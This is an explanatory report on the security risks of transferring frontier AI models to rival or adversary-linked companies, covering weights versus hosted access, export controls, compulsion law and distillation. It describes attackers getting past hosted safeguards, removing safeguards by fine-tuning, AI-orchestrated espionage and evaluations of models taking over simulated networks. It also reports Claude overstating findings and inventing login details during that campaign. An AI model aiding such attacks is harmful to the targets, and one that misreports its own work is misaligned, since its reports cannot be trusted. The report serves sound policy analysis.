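# Security risks of transferring advanced AI models to rival or adversary-linked companies

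## What counts as transferring an AI model, and to whom?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. A transfer is any arrangement that lets another company use a model, from an ordinary paid account to a copy of the model file, which developers occasionally hand over.

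Transferring an AI model raises a security problem when the recipient competes with the maker or answers to a hostile government. Governments and AI companies then have to decide whether to share the model and on what terms. Much of that decision depends on what the recipient gets, because some arrangements let the maker keep control of the model while others permanently end that control.

### Weights and hosted access

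A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once trained, the weights can be copied at little cost. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At one byte each, two trillion numbers take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

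Most customers never receive that file. They have hosted access, which means the weights stay on computers that the maker or a cloud partner controls, and the customer sends requests over a network, through either a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Every request therefore passes through a system that the maker runs. Software there can screen the request for signs of an attack, inspect the model's intermediate reasoning, filter the answer and log the exchange against the customer's account. If something looks wrong, the maker can block the request, tighten the limits or close the account. If a safeguard (the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) is faulty, the maker can also fix it for all customers at once.

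A maker can cut off use of its model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), written by lawyers, recounts that Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models for every user in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department sent it an is-informed letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Makers are less able to notice misuse. Bengio and colleagues found that determined attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and a maker can only close the accounts it suspects.

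A company that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without an account with the maker, who cannot see or log its requests. The company can undo the safety training with further training (known as fine-tuning), delete the filtering code, and keep using an old version after the maker has issued a repaired one. The maker may be able to sue for breach of contract, but it cannot shut the model off.

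### The forms a transfer can take

The table sets out the main arrangements in rough order of how much passes to the recipient.

| Form of transfer | What the recipient gets | What the maker can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports and other outputs | A finished piece of work, without use of the model | Can stop sending more; cannot take back what it sent |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Answers on demand, within the maker's limits | Can watch, restrict or end the access; cannot take back past answers |
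| Hosted access with safeguards reduced | The same, with fewer refusals in a sensitive field such as hacking | The same, though a bad customer can do more before the maker reacts |
| Weights on a partner's machines | Custody of the hardware, but no right to use or copy the model | Can delete the weights, provided the partner has made no copy |
| Weights handed over | The whole model, to run and alter | Can sue for breach of contract; cannot switch the model off |
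| Open release | The whole model, for anyone who downloads it | Almost nothing |
| Training code and staff know-how | The means to build further models | Almost nothing, beyond suing over trade secrets |

The order is rough because a transfer that gives away less is not always easier to reverse. A vulnerability report, for instance, contains one finding about one piece of software, but its disclosure cannot be undone. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws, found by Mythos Preview and its other models, to 680 open-source software projects. The maintainers benefited from a restricted model without using it, as will anyone in any country who runs the repaired software. Anthropic knew of repairs to only 629 of the flaws. The reports on the rest would be useful to an attacker, so even this smallest kind of transfer calls for some care about who receives it.

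With hosted access, the level of safeguards matters as well as the model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels. In one demonstration, the request was for a working exploit of a published flaw in a common web toolkit. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused. The version for vetted security staff wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stronger identity checks, also built the live attack and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI trained this last version mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. The extra vetting therefore gives users more permission, which OpenAI can withdraw.

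AI companies routinely put weights on a partner's machines, since few own all the computers they need, and the partner may be a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. SpaceX owns xAI, which builds rival models and runs them at a second site, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and to serve customers from them Anthropic has to load its weights onto hardware that a rival owns. The security of the weights then depends on the contract and the technical locks on the machines.

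Anthropic, in turn, depends on SpaceX for computing hardware. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, reserved the right to take the hardware back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk alone would judge what counts as harm, and called the clause a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

It is rarer for one large company to hand model weights outright to another, and the evidence for the best-known case is thin. Apple has said that it uses the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its own, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said that Apple has complete access to Gemini inside its own data centres and may use it to produce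 smaller models. The second permission allows distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

Google forbids its ordinary customers to do the same thing, but a customer with only hosted access can still try it by saving many of the model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation therefore makes the distinction between the upper and lower rows of the table less clear, because a customer can obtain part of a model's ability without receiving its file.

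An open-weight model reaches the most recipients, because anyone may download its weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, under a licence with very few conditions. Download sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it again. The leading Chinese models are downloadable, while the leading American ones remain closed, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

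Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data. The weights give the recipient one model, with the abilities it had when it was copied. The code, and people who know why it was written that way, help the recipient build the next one. US law has a category for sharing this kind of know-how. BIS's *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. In SLAC's *Deemed Export*, the Californian research laboratory warns its staff that a conversation, a look at the plans or hands-on training can each count as a release.

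Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems at the University of California, Irvine, proposed a rule based on this gradation in The Blaze article *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026). Choudhary argued that the more lasting the capability transferred, the stronger the case for requiring an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign place or person. Ordinary use of a monitored service should normally be allowed. The rule is sensible, but it fits hosted access less well when customers can use distillation to turn a monitored service into a lasting capability.

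Governments have not settled which rows of the table count as exports. The Commerce Department's June letter treated providing access to a model as an export in itself, which lawyers writing in Mondaq called a novel position. Chinese ministries proposed a narrower definition in draft controls published in October 2026. The draft would restrict exports of weights and source code for models above certain thresholds. It would also count deploying such a model overseas as an export, with easier licensing where the Chinese provider owns the foreign machines. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover use through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to put its most advanced weights on an American partner's servers, but not to serve American customers from servers in China.

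The ministries also considered company takeovers. Under interim rules that took effect with the draft, a Chinese company must register before ownership or control of a covered technology passes to a foreign entity, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A buyer who acquires an AI company can obtain its weights, code and staff without moving any files across a border.

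### Rival companies and adversary-linked companies

A rival company is any company that builds competing models, regardless of country. An adversary-linked company is one that an adversary state owns, controls or can compel, wherever it is incorporated. The two raise different concerns and need different remedies.

The first worry with a domestic rival is commercial. Apple, for example, might use Gemini to train models good enough that it no longer needs Google. Another worry is racing, where a developer that sees a competitor catching up may cut short its safety testing to stay ahead. Contracts can deal with much of the commercial risk, since both companies answer to the same courts and a breach would cost the offender money, but they do little about racing because it doesn't breach them.

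An adversary-linked company raises military and intelligence concerns because it might pass a model's abilities to an army, a spy agency or a state hacking group, willingly or under orders. A contractual promise offers less protection here, because the state that gives the order may also control the courts that would hear the complaint. "Adversary" is a relative term. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry defended the October draft on much the same grounds that American officials use, citing attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

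Many of the hard cases are both rivals and adversary-linked. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which compete with American ones, and it is also on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have ties to China's military. The published grounds for listing Alibaba are two sentences in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). They assert an indirect affiliation with the agency that holds the Chinese state's stakes in companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry. Tencent's entry is a single sentence about indirect affiliation with the army. The chipmaker SMIC is listed for indirect state ownership, which is a firmer ground and easier for outsiders to check.

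Alibaba denies any military ties and has sued to be removed from the list. In October 2026, a federal judge gave it a partial win on a side issue about lobbyists but left the listing in place (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Being on the list is evidence of what the US government believes about a company, but it is far from proof that the company would give a model to the army.

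It can be hard even to say which company is the recipient. For example, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary buys hosted access from OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic's rules exclude it.

- By place of incorporation, the subsidiary is Singaporean.
- By ownership, it belongs to a Chinese group with headquarters in Hangzhou. (Even this takes some tracing: the parent gives its own place of incorporation as the Cayman Islands in a stock exchange filing by Alibaba.)
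- By name, it is absent from the 1260H list. The Pentagon named only the parent, although for some other groups, such as the aircraft maker AVIC, it listed subsidiaries one by one.

Adding the subsidiary's name would not stop the sale. The 1260H list restricts Pentagon purchasing, not exports, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, notes that current export law leaves such subsidiaries free to buy AI services. The Commerce Department's Entity List does restrict exports, by naming foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled items, but it has had a similar gap. Traditionally, a parent's entry did not cover a legally separate subsidiary, as lawyers explained in National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). The department wrote a rule to cover foreign companies at least half-owned by listed parties, then suspended it. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027,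 according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats while holding only a minority stake. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a different test, which the department tried in November 2026 for access to large amounts of computing power. That test depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it would treat Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

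None of these tests captures the whole definition of an adversary-linked company, and the words "can compel" are the hardest to apply. A government can put pressure on any company that has staff, assets or owners within its reach. If such pressure counts as compulsion, the definition covers nearly every Chinese firm and many foreign firms with offices in China. A narrower reading would require evidence that the state has used its power over the company or is likely to, and a seller will seldom have that evidence when a new customer opens an account.

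## What could a hostile or rival recipient do with a frontier model?

A recipient could use a frontier model to break into computers, develop weapons, monitor people or build better models of its own. It could also study the model to find weaknesses in other organisations' systems that run on it. Hosted access allows each of these to some extent, and holding the weights allows more.

| Harm | With hosted access | With the weights |
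|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | Only by getting round them, request by request, until the maker closes the account | Permanently, through further training |
| Cyber operations | Possible, though the maker may notice and step in | Possible unobserved, on as many chips as the recipient has |
| Weapons and surveillance | Software, documents and analysis, using data the recipient will risk sending to the maker | The same work on closed networks with secret data |
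| The recipient's own AI research | Help with coding, and answers to train on | A finished model to build on |
| Finding weaknesses in systems that rely on the model | Trial and error, which the maker's logs record | Unlimited private testing, with a view of the model's internal calculations |

### Removing safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its safeguards. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security and China committees put the cost of removing one model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Developing a leading model costs tens of thousands of times as much.

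A customer with hosted access has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a weapons group in northern Yemen that did this for some time. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, and Anthropic eventually found and banned the accounts.

Losing the safeguards matters especially for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards work only while the maker controls the model.

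### Cyber operations

In the best-documented case of AI-run espionage, the attackers needed only hosted access to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

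The campaign had limited success, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Most of the hacking tools were standard and freely available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

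China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The objection is partly reasonable as a response to the attribution, since Anthropic's report does not explain how the company identified a state sponsor. It is weaker as a response to the description of what the model did, because Anthropic has the logs. But outsiders cannot check those logs, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls that such cases help to justify.

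Anthropic found that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to criminals and lone hackers. One group, which the company linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. None of the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's strongest models.

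Claude Mythos Preview gives a better idea of what the strongest models would add. Anthropic restricted it to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* summarises the company's account, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested whether it could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged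 16 steps and never completed the takeover.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its designers did not intend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

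The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered those partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, heavily audited networking software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

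Defenders mostly need to find flaws so that they can fix them, while an attacker also needs a working exploit. The ability to write exploits, which is the better-supported half of Anthropic's claim, would therefore help a hostile recipient more than a defender, although defenders also use exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

A recipient's gain depends on what it already has. Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute. In July 2026, the British and American governments' testing institutes tested whether Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step network attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, Woodward and Rogoyski report, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

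Attackers now use such models in real operations. The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used a similar tool, ARTEX, to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. China's embassy rejected the allegation, and the FBI's public alert about ARTEX did not attribute the breaches to anyone.

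### Weapons and surveillance

Hosted access has also been enough for military work. Anthropic reported six weapons-related cases over the past year: three in China, two in Russia and the one in Yemen. In one of the Chinese cases, a researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic linked the researcher to several Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

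The people developing weapons already had hardware and expertise, and the model mainly did work they would otherwise have needed software engineers for. The results were uneven. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

AI models also save surveillance agencies labour. A single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts is now one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

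For secret work, a model's weights would be more useful than an account. An army that types its plans into an American company's service gives that company a chance to read them, as Anthropic did here. The air-defence researcher also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the new software to it. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts, but it had no control over that model. With a frontier model's weights, the researcher could have kept the whole project on the internal network.

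China's armed forces already use AI models, apparently including American ones, for intelligence work. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, so the PLA could have downloaded them without anyone's help.

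### AI research and the search for weaknesses

A rival that builds its own models may care most about using a frontier model for research. With hosted access, it can have the model write and check code. It can also train its own models on the frontier model's outputs, a practice called distillation that makers usually forbid.

The weights would save the recipient the much larger expense of pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that losing access to other models' outputs would mainly slow post-training, whereas losing computing power would hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases. A company that receives the weights gets the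 result of pretraining without needing the computers for it.

A hostile or rival recipient could retrain the model for its own purposes or use it to train smaller ones, though it might first have to adapt the model to different chips. Chinese engineers at a Shanghai conference described this adaptation as a further burden, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

A recipient could also use the weights to prepare attacks on other users of the model. A bank's customer assistant and an army's document-sorting software may fail on the same inputs if they run on the same model. An attacker with only hosted access has to find those inputs by trial and error, and the maker may notice. With the weights, the attacker can run unlimited tests in private and trace how a small change in the input alters the result. The inputs it finds may then work on the maker's live service,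 as long as the service uses the same model or a closely related one.

A recipient would need few chips to cause this last harm, and the victim would get no warning. The case for expecting it rests more on how models work than on recorded attacks, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. A maker could reduce the risk by giving outsiders different versions of the model from the ones its government customers use.

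### When a company's access becomes its government's

A private company may not want to do any of this, but its government might compel it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that firms under Chinese control are legally required to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer.

The law people usually cite is China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help, and the text makes no exception for private companies.

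The law can be read more narrowly. The duty applies "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, gave US regulators an opinion from Chinese lawyers that the law did not let the state order the company to plant back doors in its equipment. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reading China's agencies follow, because a company that received a request would have to keep it secret.

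The wording of the law may matter less than the state's other means of pressure. Chinese companies depend on the government for licences and often for money, and they are unlikely to win a case against the security services in court. The data company WireScreen (2026) traced the ownership of five Chinese AI start-ups and found that each had a mix of capital from founders, technology companies and the state.

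China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and universities share technology, staff and facilities with the armed forces. The policy shows that the state wants such cooperation, but establishing that a given company takes part requires evidence about that company.

More public evidence exists about Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, than about most companies. The House committees' November report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations. People linked to a Chinese military hacking unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, according to World Journal's account of the House investigation, *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*. The visits are evidence of contact, but they do not show what Zhipu provided, if anything.

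The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports two further links:

- Four of Zhipu's founders worked on a project between 2018 and 2021 to analyse social media and map people's connections. Part of the money came from an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, says has very strong ties to China's main spy agency. What the founders knew of those ties is unclear, and the Chinese embassy in London called MI5's allegations baseless.
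- In August 2026 Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws that it had found in Western companies' software. It had told the companies about only 5 per cent of them, according to Garnaut Global, a consulting firm that former Australian and American security officials run. Ten days later Zhipu replaced the list with a notice that the Chinese government would manage such flaws through several databases, one of which the spy agency operates.

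The second link is more revealing because, if Garnaut Global is right, a Chinese intelligence agency gained access to the hacking-related findings of a private company's AI without needing the model itself. Zhipu did not answer questions about the research project. It has said that the US had no factual basis for putting it on the Entity List in 2025 over alleged help to the military.

The United States can compel its companies too. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court can order a communications company to help with surveillance and to keep the order secret. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

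A foreign government could therefore make much the same argument against American AI companies that Anthropic makes against Chinese ones. The main difference is that American companies can challenge orders before judges the government does not control, although the foreign intelligence court meets in secret. This court review protects Americans more than foreigners, who are the usual targets of intelligence work.

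### The cost of running a copy

A company that receives the weights still has to run them, and large models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip that runs AI models), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs about 20 of them. The weights would fill nearly all of that memory, and the model also needs some for the text it is working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

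One copy can serve several agents (instances of the model that work through a task on their own) at once. If it can serve 50 at a useful speed, a team of 10,000 agents would need 200 copies, or 4,000 accelerators. The figure of 50 is an assumption, but even if each copy could serve 100, the team would still need 2,000 accelerators.

A shortage of chips therefore limits some harms much more than others. A spy agency could easily obtain twenty accelerators, enough to run a few dozen AI agents around the clock against chosen targets. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about £65. Studying the model for weaknesses also requires few chips. Using thousands of agents to speed up AI research would require many more, and the recipient would also need those chips to serve paying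 customers and train its own models.

China's AI companies are short of such chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it needs and depends on foreign cloud computing. Engineers told the Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. New US limits on renting computing power overseas took effect in November 2026. VOA reported, citing a person familiar with Moonshot AI's operations, that losing all of its overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

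The limit on access to advanced chips has gaps. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that some of Nvidia's best chips had reached Chinese hands, and that two of Nvidia's American customers belonged to Chinese-owned groups. Zhipu appears to train largely on Nvidia chips through a Chinese cloud company, despite being on the Entity List, according to a CNN investigation described in World Journal. CNN did not establish which chips Zhipu used or whether its access was legal. Zhipu said in its 2025 prospectus that it had bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023.

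Hosted access avoids the shortage because the customer uses the provider's chips. For a Chinese company that wants thousands of agents, a large account with an American provider could be more useful than a copy of the weights, which it has too few chips to run. The provider can cut off the account, but until then it supplies the computing power the company most lacks. American rivals don't face the same shortage. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre alone could run thousands of copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

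A copy of the weights also loses its advantage over time, because the maker keeps improving its models and does not send the improvements. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking tasks, in June. In August, Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. A Chinese company that had received Mythos Preview's weights in April would therefore have had about a five-month lead in building exploits over anyone who could download Zhipu's model.

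In five months, the recipient could do serious damage by breaking into networks and leaving itself a way back in, or by using the copy to improve its own models. The copy would remain useful for attacks after that, because many system owners take months or years to fix the flaws it can exploit.

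## How much can a company copy through ordinary paid access?

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without receiving its weights. It works well for some skills, and the data costs little compared with developing a frontier model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several of China's leading AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Whether those companies depend on distillation is much less certain.

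### How distillation works

The original method, published in 2015, trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually cannot do this, because the service does not give them those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in the newsletter Interconnects that people now use "distillation" for something simpler, which is training on text that a stronger model wrote. It has four steps:

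1. Choose the prompts. The company collects or writes tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing faulty code. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert calls this step often the hardest, and puts a typical set at about a million prompts.
2. Collect the answers. The company sends the prompts to the teacher and saves what comes back. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, which is the working a model writes before its final answer. Makers often hide or summarise that working.
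3. Filter the answers. The company throws out wrong or badly written ones. Software can check code and mathematics automatically, while other subjects need a person or another model as the judge.
4. Fine-tune the student. The company trains its own model to predict the teacher's text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word).

A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Anthropic reported that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, judge its models' answers and clean its training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for its own models. Both companies were using Claude more as a research assistant than as a model to copy, though Anthropic's rules forbid them from doing this too.

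### What the student learns

A model trained to predict another model's text easily picks up its style. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, but text by Claude is also common on the public web, so Kimi may have picked up the name there.

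Reasoning, coding and the ability to use software tools also transfer fairly well. Anthropic said that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges (a request and the model's reply) than the Chinese companies had collected, but it published no figures. Lambert expects the largest gains in fields that are new to the student model, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

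How much a company can copy may depend heavily on how it uses the teacher. In Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 technical report, a student that learned from finished answers scored 55.0 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The score rose to 74.4 per cent when the student attempted the problems itself and the teacher graded its attempts, which took about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning required. Alibaba owned both models, but Microsoft researchers later showed that a similar method can work with only the teacher's text.

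Other abilities are harder to copy. Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading fully open reasoning datasets struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often got better results from a smaller model. Some teachers made the student worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires the student to practise on its own attempts, which a company cannot replace with another model's answers. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, which is a serious limit for Chinese companies because they are short of chips.

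According to Anthropic, a student model does not inherit its teacher's safeguards. A model trained on a teacher's coding answers has learned little about when to refuse a request. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with almost every task. Anthropic gave no numbers for this finding, which is important enough that outsiders should test it.

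Some evidence suggests that a student model can absorb its teacher's unstated tendencies. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic and several other organisations had a teacher model that liked owls write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to like owls too, but only if both models had started from the same base model. A rival that builds its own base model is therefore unlikely to pick up a teacher's hidden traits in this way, whether good or bad.

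The teacher model's safeguards also limit what a customer can collect. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to gather hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

### The accusations of 2026

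American suspicions date from January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the industry. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The accusations became more detailed in 2026:

- In February, OpenAI told the House China committee that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reported.
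- On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. He named no company. He also wrote that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals, according to Asia Times.
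- On 10 June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.
- On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of possible sanctions, The Standard reported.
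- On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.
- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

In the joint advisory, the US government's most detailed account, the agencies wrote that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes lists of the American models each company used and why. Alibaba, for example, wanted better customer service and agents for Qwen. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S.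 AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models.

Anthropic's September report gave larger counts than its February one, and covered more companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
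| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The 151 million exchanges overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

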